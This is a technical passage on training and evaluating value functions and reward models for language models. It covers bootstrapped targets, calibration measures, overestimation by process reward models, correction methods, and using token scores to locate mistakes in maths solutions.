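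### Learning from the model's later scores

Bootstrapping applies the same idea without rollouts, by using the network's own later scores as labels. Maystre and colleagues compute the target $z_t$ backward from the end of the text. At the last token it is the actual outcome, and before that it is

$$z_t = \lambda\, z_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{t+1},$$

where $p_{t+1}$ is the network's current score one token later. With λ = 1, this copies the outcome to every token. With λ = 0, each token learns only from the next score. Training takes almost no extra time, because the network computes these scores anyway.

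To show why this can reduce the data needed, they analyse a process with several layers of $W$ states each. From any state, the process moves to a random state in the next layer, and the last layer leads to success half the time. Monte Carlo learning estimates the value of a first-layer state only from the runs that started there. Bootstrapping also uses runs that started elsewhere and later passed through the same states. With enough data, its expected squared error is $W$ times smaller than that of Monte Carlo learning.

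Text doesn't have this structure, since two different prefixes never become the same prefix later. Suppose a prefix occurs in eight samples. Five continue with one token, and four of those succeed. The other three continue with a different token, and two of those succeed. If the model stored a separate score for each prefix, bootstrapping would give 5/8 × 4/5 + 3/8 × 2/3 = 6/8, the same as the Monte Carlo average. Any benefit of bootstrapping for text must therefore come from the network treating different prefixes as similar, for instance when two solutions reach the same equation in different words. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theory no longer strictly applies to language models.

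Their experiments still favour some bootstrapping. On the medical abstracts, it raised accuracy after four tokens from 30.5% with copied labels to 33.7%, and accuracy on complete abstracts from 81.1% to 81.8%. The copied-label method needed a model about ten times larger to match these results. For complete texts, the best values of λ across the four tasks were between 0.8 and 0.98.

They also trained 0.5-billion-parameter verifiers on GSM8K solutions. After eight generated tokens, the bootstrapped verifier ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time, clearly more often than the verifier trained on copied labels. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the solutions after ten tokens saved 23% to 33% of the generated tokens at equal accuracy. The baselines were ordinary best-of-N and majority voting, so this result shows that early scores are useful, but not how much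 of the saving came from bootstrapping.

These verifiers' scores are not values of the generator, because the training set contained exactly one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. If the generator solves a problem 90% of the time, the optimal score on this balanced data is 0.5 before it writes anything, and a later prefix with a true value of 0.5 gets a score of only 0.1. Balancing doesn't change the ranking of solutions to the same problem, but it affects any use that needs probabilities.

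In robotics, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that bootstrapped training produced more temporally consistent scores than Monte Carlo training on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The Monte Carlo version gave high scores throughout a successful attempt, with little difference between the start, when the outcome was still uncertain, and the end. However, scores can be consistent without being accurate, as they would be from a model that always outputs 0.5.

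The same caution applies to *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a process reward model on bootstrapped targets. The average gap between successive estimates fell from 0.281 to 0.174, and the paper reports gains of up to 6.6% in picking answers and 23.7% in tree search. But it also adds to each target a reward that depends on the step's correctness and length, then limits the total to between 0 and 1. By its formulas, a correct step earns at least 1, so when the target looks only one step ahead, every correct step before the last has a target of 1, whatever the model's score for the next step. The scores are therefore not success probabilities, and bootstrapping may not be the main cause of the gains.

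### How errors spread backward

The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the standard summary that bootstrapped estimates are biased but often have lower variance than Monte Carlo estimates. The bias comes from copying errors in the model's own scores into the targets, as at the fork in the algebra example, and its size depends on λ. In the targets that Maystre and colleagues use, the actual outcome has weight $\lambda^{m}$ at a token $m$ places before the end, and the model's own scores have the remaining weight.

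Suppose the network gives every prefix in the last part of a solution a score that is 0.2 too high. At λ = 0.98 and 50 tokens from the end, the outcome has a weight of 0.36, so the target is about 0.13 too high. At λ = 0.8 the outcome has practically no weight, so the target is about 0.2 too high.

Training can correct such errors from the end backward, because the last token's score is always trained on the real outcome. The errors persist if the network can't detect what is wrong with the later text, or if training stops before the corrections reach the opening. Unlike the target in Q-learning, this one doesn't take a maximum, so the copied errors have no built-in upward bias. But they are harder to notice than noise, because the scores before and after the affected tokens agree.

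### Squared error, cross-entropy and weights

Cobbe and colleagues found that squared error and cross-entropy performed about equally, but Sun and colleagues found that the difference depended on the base model. In a beam search on MATH, the DeepSeek verifier reached 42.6% with squared error and 46.8% with cross-entropy. The Qwen verifier did slightly better with squared error, at 56.0% against 55.2%. A third loss, in which the network predicts a distribution over possible values, was about level with cross-entropy before Sun and colleagues added the combined labels, so none of the three is clearly best.

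The weight each prefix gets can matter more for what the scores mean. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) describes a method that copies the outcome to every prefix but gives later prefixes more weight, which seems sensible because early labels are the noisiest. However, the weights add up to 1 within each text, so a given prefix counts for much less in a long text than in a short one. For the earlier example of a prefix with six correct solutions of 100 tokens and two wrong ones of 200, the best score becomes 0.92, compared with 0.86 when each solution's losses are averaged and 0.75 when all occurrences count equally. Weights that depend only on a token's position would favour later prefixes without this distortion.

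### Turning a preference model into a value function

Preference reward models trained only on full responses have no labels before the last token. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such models may give unfinished responses arbitrary scores. This is consistent with the near-chance accuracy of Nikulkov's ordinary preference models on half-finished responses.

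Two other papers seem to contradict this. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between a reward model's score after 100 tokens and its final score. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports correlations rising from 0.51 after the first block of text to 0.97 after the third, on 50 prompts. These correlations are computed across different prompts, and some prompts may receive higher scores whatever the response, which would raise the correlations. Nikulkov removes this effect by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Some responses in the *InCo-DPO* test were also shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. The intermediate scores of an ordinary preference model may therefore carry some information, but not enough to treat them as values.

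As a remedy, *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* proposes training on pairs of unfinished responses, labelled by which full response people preferred. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also removes pairs that a second reward model ranks the other way. Training on such pairs teaches the model to predict which beginning is more likely to lead to the preferred response, but not the final score.

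Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modeling, trains the model to predict its own final score. It keeps the usual preference loss at the last token and adds two terms. If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $K$ is the last token, they are

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K}(r_k-r_K)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_{k-1}-r_k)^2.$$

The first is a Monte Carlo loss with the model's final score as the outcome, and the second is a bootstrapped loss with the next score as the target. In both, the training code holds the later score fixed. If it didn't, the best score under the smoothness term would be halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, so it would not be a value.

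The result is a value function that predicts the reward model's own final score. If that score is wrong for a response, accurate earlier scores will predict the wrong score. The value function's implied policy is whatever produced the training responses.

Nikulkov trained seven models of different sizes and types on Skywork, a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, and held out a tenth of it for testing. With the added terms, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, ranked half-finished responses correctly 88.9% of the time, up from 60.1%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 51.1% to 84.7%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained much less, from 52.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy on complete responses changed by at most 0.6 percentage points for any of the seven models.

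Nikulkov tried the method of Maystre and colleagues, with λ set to 0.95, on these preference data with six models, and it did worse on half-finished responses in all six. A third method, which computes scores from the ratio of two language models' probabilities, did best on half-finished responses with several smaller models but lost 6 to 11 points on complete responses.

Further runs with the Llama model show what each term contributes and what happens when it gets too much weight:

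| Added term and weight | Accuracy, full responses | Accuracy, first halves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 53.4% |
| Lookahead, 0.01 | 92.7% | 77.9% |
| Lookahead, 0.1 | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| Lookahead, 1 | 72.8% | 68.4% |
| Smoothness, 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% |
| Smoothness, 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Smoothness, 10 | 87.3% | 76.7% |
| Lookahead 0.01 and smoothness 0.1 | 92.5% | 84.7% |

Small weights on both terms together did better on half-finished responses than any weight on either term alone. Too much weight made the final score worse, and eventually the earlier scores too, since they learn from it. Nikulkov says that holding the final score fixed slows this damage, but the paper's tables show the opposite. At a lookahead weight of 1, accuracy on full responses was 72.8% with the final score held fixed and 83.8% without, so either the claim is wrong or the table captions are swapped.

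The improvement carries over only partly to other data. The Llama model ranked the first halves of responses correctly 84.6% of the time on held-out Skywork data, but only 71.1% on UltraFeedback and 58.0% on Helpful-Harmless, two other preference datasets. Its accuracy on full responses fell similarly, from 92.1% to 75.4% and 62.6%.

In one example, a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the mistake and partly recovered as the later numbers proved correct. To test more widely how well the scores locate mistakes, Nikulkov trained a version on maths solutions labelled only by their final answers and ran it on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. It averaged 44.9 out of 100, compared with 43.2 for the next best model trained on outcomes alone. A 7-billion-parameter model trained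 on step labels scored 73.5.

### Are the scores true expectations?

Nikulkov checked the intermediate scores for bias and for the size of their prediction error. Early scores were too low for responses that people preferred and too high for those they rejected, and both errors shrank as the response went on. Even a perfect forecaster underestimates the cases that later turn out well, so this bias is not a fault. The size of the prediction error decreased steadily but didn't reach zero, partly because the score often jumps at the token that ends the response. Until then, the response could still add a mistake or a correction.

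In the third and most demanding test, the error was still correlated with the current score, which would not happen if the score were a true conditional expectation. High scores tended to rise further and low scores to fall further, so the intermediate scores were too close to their average, and spreading them out would have made them more accurate. All three tests treat the model's own final score as the truth, so they don't show whether that score correctly measures the quality of the response.

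### The frozen model as critic

A model that predicts its own final score could also serve as the critic in PPO. Nikulkov tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, using one frozen model for both the final reward and the values. This used 27% less peak memory than ordinary PPO and took 19% less time per training step, while scores from a separate reward model stayed about the same. The frozen model was useful as a critic from the start, while an ordinary critic took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate.

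In another version, the critic had a small trainable add-on. On 1,000 prompts, a language model acting as judge chose the resulting policy 33.7% of the time and the policy from ordinary PPO 34.3%. This comparison didn't include the fully frozen critic, so the evidence of equal quality for that version comes only from reward-model scores.

The trial also used λ = 1, the setting where a critic's errors matter least. At this setting, the critic's value is only subtracted from the outcome, and *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) describes the result as unbiased but noisier than at lower settings. If the critic's value at a prefix is 0.3 too high, the advantage of every possible next token falls by 0.3. Because the probabilities of those tokens add up to 1, the error doesn't favour any token on average and only adds noise. Replacing the critic with a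 constant would also leave the expected policy gradient unchanged, but the paper reports no run with a constant.

The experiment therefore shows that the frozen model reduces noise adequately as a baseline, but it barely tests whether the model assigns credit to the right tokens. At the common default of 0.95, the critic's overly cautious estimates would directly affect the policy's updates.

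## Testing the scores against fresh completions

Anyone who can run a policy can check a reward model's scores against the policy's actual success rates:

1. Sample solutions to new problems from the intended policy, at its intended temperature and length limit.
2. Cut each solution at several points and record the reward model's score for each prefix.
3. Have the same policy complete each prefix several times, and grade the answers.
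4. Compare the share of correct answers with the score.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each problem and eight completions from the end of each step. With 500 problems and 20 steps per solution, this would require 640,000 completions.

A smaller test can still measure the average bias. For a fixed number of completions, completing many prefixes once is better than completing a few prefixes eight times, because a new prefix adds more information than a repeat. The original ending of a held-out solution counts as one completion, so a rough test needs no extra sampling. Measuring the error at a particular prefix does require repeated completions, and even eight of them leave the estimated success rate with a standard deviation of up to 0.18. Prefixes from the same problem tend to have similar errors, so thousands of prefixes from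 60 problems provide much less evidence than the same number from different problems.

### Four measures of error

Let $s_i$ be the score of prefix $i$ and $\hat p_i$ the share of its $N$ completions that are correct.

The signed error is $s_i - \hat p_i$. Its mean is positive if the model overestimates on average.

The Brier score is the mean of $(s_i - \hat p_i)^2$. As in training, noise in the outcomes keeps even a perfect model's score above zero. When the true value is 0.5, a perfect model's Brier score is 0.25 with one completion per prefix and 0.03 with eight, so Brier scores from tests with different numbers of completions aren't comparable. Subtracting $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)/(N-1)$ from each squared error removes the noise's contribution on average.

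Expected calibration error (ECE) groups prefixes into bins by score. In each bin it takes the absolute difference between the mean score and the mean success rate, then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of prefixes.

The last measure is the correlation between the signed error and the score. A calibrated model's errors average zero at every score level, so the correlation is zero.

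In the earlier example, a subtle slip separates prefixes with a true value of 0.9 from an equal number with a true value of 0.3. The table compares four models on this example, assuming that different scores fall into different bins and that there are enough completions to ignore noise.

| Scores for the two halves | Mean signed error | Brier score | ECE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
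| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | none |
| 1.0 and 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | none |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | negative |

Positive and negative errors can cancel, as they do for the model that outputs 0.7 and 0.5. Its scores are too close to the average, the same fault Nikulkov found in preference models through their residual correlation. That correlation does not detect a constant offset, such as scores that are always 0.1 too high.

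A model that gives every prefix the same score has an ECE of zero if that score equals the average success rate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) therefore also compares models by Brier score and log loss, which reward scores that distinguish good prefixes from bad ones. ECE also depends on the bins. If the scores 0.7 and 0.5 fell into the same bin, their errors would cancel and the ECE would be zero. With very few prefixes per bin, noise inflates the ECE, because it uses the absolute value of each bin's error and chance differences can't cancel across bins.

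The Brier score detects all of these faults, but it doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, or whether the model is miscalibrated or merely uninformative. A useful test therefore also reports the signed error and a plot of success rate against score.

### Sorting by the eventual result

Splitting prefixes by how their solutions ended makes even a perfect model look biased, because the split uses information that wasn't available when the model scored the prefix. Suppose every prefix has a true value of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. The scores will look 0.5 too low among the solutions that succeeded, where every outcome is 1, and 0.5 too high among those that failed, where every outcome is 0.

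Comparing the scores with fresh completions fixes this for a perfect model, because the new completions don't depend on how the original solution ended, but not for a calibrated model with incomplete information. An example is the model that gives 0.6 to every prefix in the table. Three quarters of the successful solutions come from the half with a true value of 0.9, so fresh completions of their prefixes succeed 75% of the time and the score looks 0.15 too low. For the failed solutions, the fresh success rate is 37.5% and the score looks 0.225 too high. Grouping prefixes by information available at the time of scoring, such as the problem set, the policy or the score itself, avoids this error.

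### Process reward models read as probabilities

Park and colleagues tested six generators on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems similar to those used to train the reward models, and on 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Their main reward model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table gives its errors before and after a correction they fitted on 500 other MATH problems.

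| Generator | MATH500, Brier | MATH500, ECE | AIME, Brier | AIME, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.194 → 0.003 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 → 0.121 | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.227 → 0.041 | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 → 0.127 | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.330 → 0.073 | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 → 0.082 | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.289 → 0.072 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
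| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 → 0.089 | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.385 → 0.078 | 0.476 → 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 → 0.083 | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.414 → 0.069 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

Before the correction, most of the error was overestimation. Park and colleagues also report a positive Brier score, which counts only the scores that were too high. This score made up 71% to 92% of the full Brier score on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME.

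They conclude that overestimation grows for weaker generators and for harder, unfamiliar problems. Five of the six generators do have larger errors on AIME than on the easier MATH500. But weaker generators have clearly larger errors only on MATH500, where the smaller Llama and Qwen models have larger errors than the bigger ones. On AIME, the weakest generator, Llama-3.2-1B, has the smallest error and the strongest, R1-Qwen-7B, has the largest. This may be because the weakest model makes obvious mistakes, while the stronger models write plausible solutions that still end in a wrong answer.

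After correction, the error for Llama-3.2-1B is near zero, but this model solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems on a single try, so giving every prefix a score of zero would produce about the same error.

Park and colleagues tested process reward models and read their scores as success probabilities, so these results don't show that outcome reward models overestimate. They describe the main model's training labels as a filtered consensus of human and automated judgements. In the earlier algebra example, a model trained to judge steps could correctly score the expansion near 1, but that score would be about 0.6 too high as an estimate of the probability of success.

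### What outcome-trained models show

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, provide a more direct test. They froze a policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics to predict, at every token of its solutions, the final outcome. They then compared the critics' scores with the average results of several fresh completions. Although they call these models critics, the training matches Lambert's description of an outcome reward model, except that it uses squared error instead of cross-entropy.

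| Test problems | Mean squared error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out problems from the training source | 0.067 | 0.26 |
| MATH500 | 0.131 | 0.36 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.058 | 0.24 |

Even on familiar problems, the scores were typically off by about a quarter of the full range. The error was lower on AIME, but if the policy almost always fails, the true values are close to zero, and a model can get a small error by giving low scores throughout. The lower error therefore doesn't mean that the critic was better at scoring those problems.

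The AIME error is still much smaller than the 0.19 to 0.41 that Park and colleagues measured for an uncorrected process reward model. This suggests that severe overestimation on hard problems isn't inevitable when a model learns from the outcomes of the policy it scores. The comparison is loose because the generators differ. Squaring the errors removes their sign, so the experiment can't show whether outcome-trained models tend to overestimate their own policy.

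Larger models didn't reliably help. Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size. The average error was similar at every size, but the error varied sharply between runs. They argue that computing a value can take more sequential steps than a network can do in one pass. In support of this, a critic that reasoned in text before giving its estimate had a lower error on all four problem sets, at 0.053 on the familiar problems and 0.025 on AIME.

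In a smaller test, Manvi and colleagues found the largest errors in the middle of solutions. They too measured squared error, which doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low.

### Why the error can go either way

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate a model's error for its data policy from the error that arises when another policy writes the rest. For a prefix $x$,

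$$s(x) - V^{\text{new}}(x) = \big[s(x) - V^{\text{data}}(x)\big] + \big[V^{\text{data}}(x) - V^{\text{new}}(x)\big].$$

The second bracket, the difference in true value between the two policies, remains even if the model is perfect.

In the earlier example with Jeff and Brad, the same opening has a value of 0.86 under the strong policy and 0.30 under the weak one. A perfect model trained on the strong policy's solutions therefore overestimates the weak policy's chances by 0.56, and one trained on the weak policy's solutions underestimates the strong policy's chances by the same amount.

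Qiao and colleagues tested this on maths problems with images. They trained their reward model on the success rates of rollouts, so its training target was a value. Its errors were centred on zero for familiar problems attempted by the policy that had supplied the labels. With a weaker, 2-billion-parameter policy, its scores were too high on average even on a familiar problem set, and were further off on MathVision, an unfamiliar one.

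In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) found the opposite error when they tested Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model with labels from automated rollouts, on solutions from the same six generators. On MATH500, overestimates made up 95% of the Brier score for Llama-3.2-1B, while underestimates made up 63% and 69% for the two R1 generators, which learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Math-Shepherd likely underestimated the R1 models because they can recover from positions where the policy behind its labels usually failed. On AIME, however, it mostly overestimated the R1 models too, so the direction of the error depends on the problems as well as the policies.

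A model that knows the subject still needs to know about the policy whose success it is estimating. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the success probabilities of their 8-billion-parameter policy. Its mean squared error was 0.164, which fell to 0.129 when they gave GPT-5 the policy's size and average success rate and asked it to infer the policy's abilities from the partial solution. Their trained critic, a much smaller model that also reasoned in text, had an error of 0.051 with the same information.

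### What overestimation costs

A developer can use a score to decide how many completions to sample. If each is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. To get at least one correct completion with probability $C$, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up to a whole number. Park and colleagues use this formula to set the sampling budget for each problem.

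A developer who wants a 95% chance of at least one correct completion will draw 4 samples if the model predicts a success rate of 0.6. If the true rate is 0.3, the chance with 4 samples is only $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, and reaching 95% takes 9 samples. If the model predicts 0.3 and the true rate is 0.6, the developer wastes computation by drawing 9 samples when 4 would have been enough.

A developer can miss the target even with calibrated scores. The model in the earlier example gives 0.6 to every prefix, though half have a true value of 0.9 and half 0.3. With 4 samples, the chance of success is almost 100% for the first half and 76% for the second, or 88% on average. The higher chance on easy problems doesn't make up for the shortfall on hard ones. To meet the target, a developer needs a cautious estimate of each success rate, because one that is right on average can be too high for hard problems.

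Park and colleagues tested the formula with a 99% target and a maximum of 64 samples. The reward model scored each problem before the generator wrote anything. On MATH500, its uncorrected scores were so high that the formula gave an average budget of about one sample per problem. The budget was the same for all six generators because the scores depended only on the problem, not on which generator would attempt it.

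For Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 22.6% with a single answer and 47.6% when the reward model picked the best of 64. Budgets based on the uncorrected scores gave 22.8%, losing almost all of that benefit. Budgets based on the corrected scores used about 41 samples per problem and reached 46.2%. With Qwen-2.5-7B, they used about 15 samples and reached 83.7%, compared with 85.4% for all 64. On AIME, they were at least 91% of the maximum for every generator, so they saved few samples.

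### Repairing the scores

The simplest corrections apply one function to all scores. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a constant. Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases, and histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate in its bin. Park and colleagues found that these methods often worked for weak generators, whose scores were consistently too high, but usually failed on AIME. These functions take only the score as input, so if a score of 0.9 corresponds to a success rate of 0.8 on familiar problems and 0.2 on AIME, no single function can correct both.

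Their own repair instead fine-tunes a small add-on to the reward model, so the correction can depend on the text. It uses quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the success rate instead of its mean. For an estimate $q$ and a measured success rate $\hat p$, the loss is

$$\beta\max(0,\hat p-q) + (1-\beta)\max(0,q-\hat p).$$

At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. The loss is lowest when 10% of the success rates for similar prefixes fall below $q$, which makes $q$ a cautious estimate. Park and colleagues trained outputs for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They used the 50th for the calibration results in the table and the 10th for setting budgets.

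They also prove a guarantee for the lower estimate. With a 99% target and a 10% chance that the estimate is too high, sampling succeeds at least 89% of the time. The proof assumes a perfect way to recognize a correct answer, no limit on the number of samples, and test problems from the same distribution as the calibration problems. The last assumption doesn't hold for AIME.

Noise in the rollouts makes the lower estimate more cautious than necessary. Suppose every prefix has a true value of 0.5. With eight rollouts each, the 10th percentile of the measured rates is 0.25. Using 0.25 instead of 0.5 raises the number of samples needed for a 95% target from 5 to 11.

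Quantile regression can also produce contradictory estimates, such as a 60th percentile below the 50th. In May 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed preventing this with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible. When the values are single numbers and movement is measured by squared distance, this preserves their order, so the lowest value maps to the lowest and the median to the median. The resulting curve covers every percentile and never decreases. Ma and colleagues trained networks to produce this curve from the reward model's internal representation of each prefix, so a developer can read off any percentile without retraining.

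The table shows the average change in the Brier score across the six generators. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Reward model | Test set | Optimal transport | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | MATH500 | −43.6% | −24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | AIME | −65.9% | −46.9% |
| ReasonEval | MATH500 | −18.0% | −21.4% |
| ReasonEval | AIME | −43.8% | −36.3% |
| Math-Shepherd | MATH500 | −5.8% | +15.8% |
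| Math-Shepherd | AIME | +52.2% | +62.4% |

Both repairs made Math-Shepherd's scores much less accurate on AIME. For R1-Qwen-7B, optimal transport worsened the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.47. Math-Shepherd had mostly underestimated this generator on MATH problems, so a correction fitted to those problems would tend to raise its scores. Its AIME scores were already too high, so raising them would increase the error.

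The comparison between the two repairs is also less clear than it appears in the table. The MATH500 figures include problems that Ma and colleagues used for fitting. They used the mean prediction for optimal transport but the median for quantile regression, although the mean minimizes the Brier score. Their quantile regression was also a single linear layer, which is simpler than Park and colleagues' fine-tuning.

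Park and colleagues report lower corrected errors on AIME than optimal transport for every generator, including 0.07 against 0.29 for R1-Qwen-7B. However, the two papers report different uncorrected Brier scores for the same reward model, generator and competitions, 0.41 in one and 0.72 in the other. The evidence for overestimation is therefore stronger than the evidence about its exact size or about which correction works better.

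Qiao and colleagues take a third approach, training several outputs on the same data, giving more weight to those that best predict held-out rollouts, and then shifting weight toward lower scores. On four image-based benchmarks, this reduced the average Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173. The downward shift works only when the outputs disagree. If they all predicted a stronger policy's success rate of 0.86, the score would stay at 0.86 however they were weighted. If the new policy is stronger than the one that generated the training data, the scores already underestimate its success rate, and the shift makes this error worse.

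### Calibration and ranking

A correction that preserves the order of the scores can't change which answer ranks first. For example, if three answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the correction changes these to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2, the first answer still has the highest score. The corrected scores may lead a developer to draw more samples or decline to answer, but they won't help to choose among the existing answers.

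This holds when each answer has a single score. Lambert notes that developers can also combine an outcome reward model's token scores into one score for the whole response. Correcting the token scores can then change the ranking. Suppose one answer has token scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and another has 0.6 and 0.6. Their averages are 0.55 and 0.60, so the second ranks higher. Squaring every token score preserves the order of the individual scores, but the averages become 0.425 and 0.36, so the first ranks higher.

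Corrections based on the text can also change the ranking, because they may adjust two equal scores differently. Neither Park and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested whether this helps in choosing an answer. Both used the corrected scores to decide how many samples to draw and the original scores to pick among them. Qiao and colleagues did rank answers by corrected scores, and picking the best of 16 gave an average accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for a standard process reward model.

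Good calibration doesn't ensure good ranking either. Park and colleagues found ReasonEval fairly well calibrated before correction, but using it to pick from 64 answers by Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 reduced accuracy from 79.9% to 75.0%. The Qwen reward model, whose scores were inflated, raised accuracy to 85.4% in the same test. Ma and colleagues measured similar uncorrected Brier scores for the two reward models, so the difference in ranking is better established than the difference in calibration.

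Shan and colleagues tested how well outcome-trained critics rank possible next segments of a solution. With two candidates, the critic picked the one with the higher measured success rate 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With eight, it picked the best 20.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Noise in the measured success rates probably caused some of the misses, since several candidates may be almost equally good. The critic that reasoned in text did better on the same test, at 71.1% with two candidates and 33.2% with eight.

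## Using the scores to find where a solution went wrong

If a reward model scores every token, a developer can look for the point where a solution became less likely to reach the correct answer. Developers usually split the solution into steps, often at line breaks, read the score at the end of each step, and apply a rule to pick out the first mistake. *GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) flags the first step with a score of 0.5 or lower. Nikulkov tried both the difference and the ratio between each step's score and the previous one.

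In one of Nikulkov's examples, the task is to find x from x + y = 3 and x = y + 1. The score stays level through two correct steps and drops sharply at the third, which wrongly concludes from 2y = 2 that y = 2. The drop locates the mistake here because a competent policy would normally have solved the problem from the second step. But the score estimates the data policy's chance of success, which can fall even when the solution contains no mistake.

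### Where value and correctness differ

A shop cuts a 6-metre ribbon into pieces of 3/4 metre and sells each piece for 5 dollars. How much money does it take in? Suppose the data policy is bad at dividing by fractions. The table shows one of its solutions step by step, with invented values.

| Text so far | Value | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.40 | |
| Step 1: The number of pieces is 6 ÷ 3/4. | 0.20 | Yes |
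| Step 2: 6 ÷ 3/4 = 4.5. | 0.05 | No |
| Step 3: But 4.5 pieces use less than 4 metres, so I should have multiplied by 4/3. That gives 8 pieces. | 0.95 | Yes, and it repairs step 2 |
| Step 4: 8 × 5 = 40 dollars. | 1.00 | Yes |

Before the policy has written anything, the value is below 0.5 because the problem is hard for the policy. Step 1 is correct but halves the value, because it leads away from a more reliable method. When the policy counts pieces instead, four to every 3 metres, it succeeds 60% of the time. Step 2 is wrong, but the policy corrects the error and still gets the right answer, so an outcome label marks every step as 1, including step 2.

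A cut-off of 0.5 wrongly flags step 1. The largest difference also flags step 1, because the value falls by 0.20 there and by only 0.15 at step 2, where the mistake is. The ratio correctly flags step 2, because the value falls to a quarter of its previous level there and only to half at step 1. But ratios of small scores are sensitive to small changes. If the model gave 0.10 instead of 0.05 after step 2, the two steps would tie.

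The mistake causes such a small drop because the policy usually makes it. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy makes the mistake at this point, and let $V_{\text{right}}$ and $V_{\text{wrong}}$ be the values after a correct and an incorrect step. The value beforehand is the average of the two, so the drop at the mistake is

$$(1-q)(V_{\text{right}} - V_{\text{wrong}}).$$

In the example, $q$ is 5/6 and $V_{\text{right}}$ is 0.95, so the drop is 0.15. If the policy made this mistake only one time in ten, the drop would be 0.81. A mistake that the policy always makes causes no drop, so even a perfect value function is better at finding occasional slips than systematic misunderstandings.

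Value and correctness nearly coincide if the policy almost always succeeds after sound reasoning and almost never after a mistake. A stronger policy is more likely to succeed after sound reasoning, but it may also succeed more often after a mistake because it corrects more of its own errors.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, also distinguish a step's correctness from its value and argue that training process reward models on rollouts conflates them. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* separates the two by training one output on a language model's judgements of each step and another on future success.

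### Errors flagged in valid solutions

Havrilla and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to get models to revise their own solutions. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two sets of word problems, GSM8K and the easier SVAMP, where most problems need three steps or fewer. They trained outcome reward models on each policy's solutions and looked at the scores after each step.

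Outcome reward models have been found to "hallucinate error steps" because they predict that the policy that generated their training data will fail. If that policy nearly always fails at division, the model gives a division problem a low score before the first step. On the GSM8K training set, a 7-billion-parameter reward model classified 42% of correct solutions as incorrect.

Their alternative, the stepwise ORM, trains on rollouts. The policy writes eight completions from the end of each step, and the step is labeled 1 if at least one completion reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often each model classified steps and final answers correctly.

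| Problems and model size | Steps, ORM | Steps, stepwise ORM | Final answers, ORM | Final answers, stepwise ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7 billion | 74% | 79% | 82% | 79% |
| GSM8K, 13 billion | 73% | 81% | 85% | 80% |
| SVAMP, 7 billion | 77% | 78% | 75% | 74% |
| SVAMP, 13 billion | 85% | 87% | 82% | 79% |

The stepwise model was better than the ordinary model at judging steps, mostly on the harder problems, and worse at judging final answers. We should expect this if the ordinary model estimates a value, because knowing that the policy usually fails at division helps to predict the result but not to decide whether a particular division is right.

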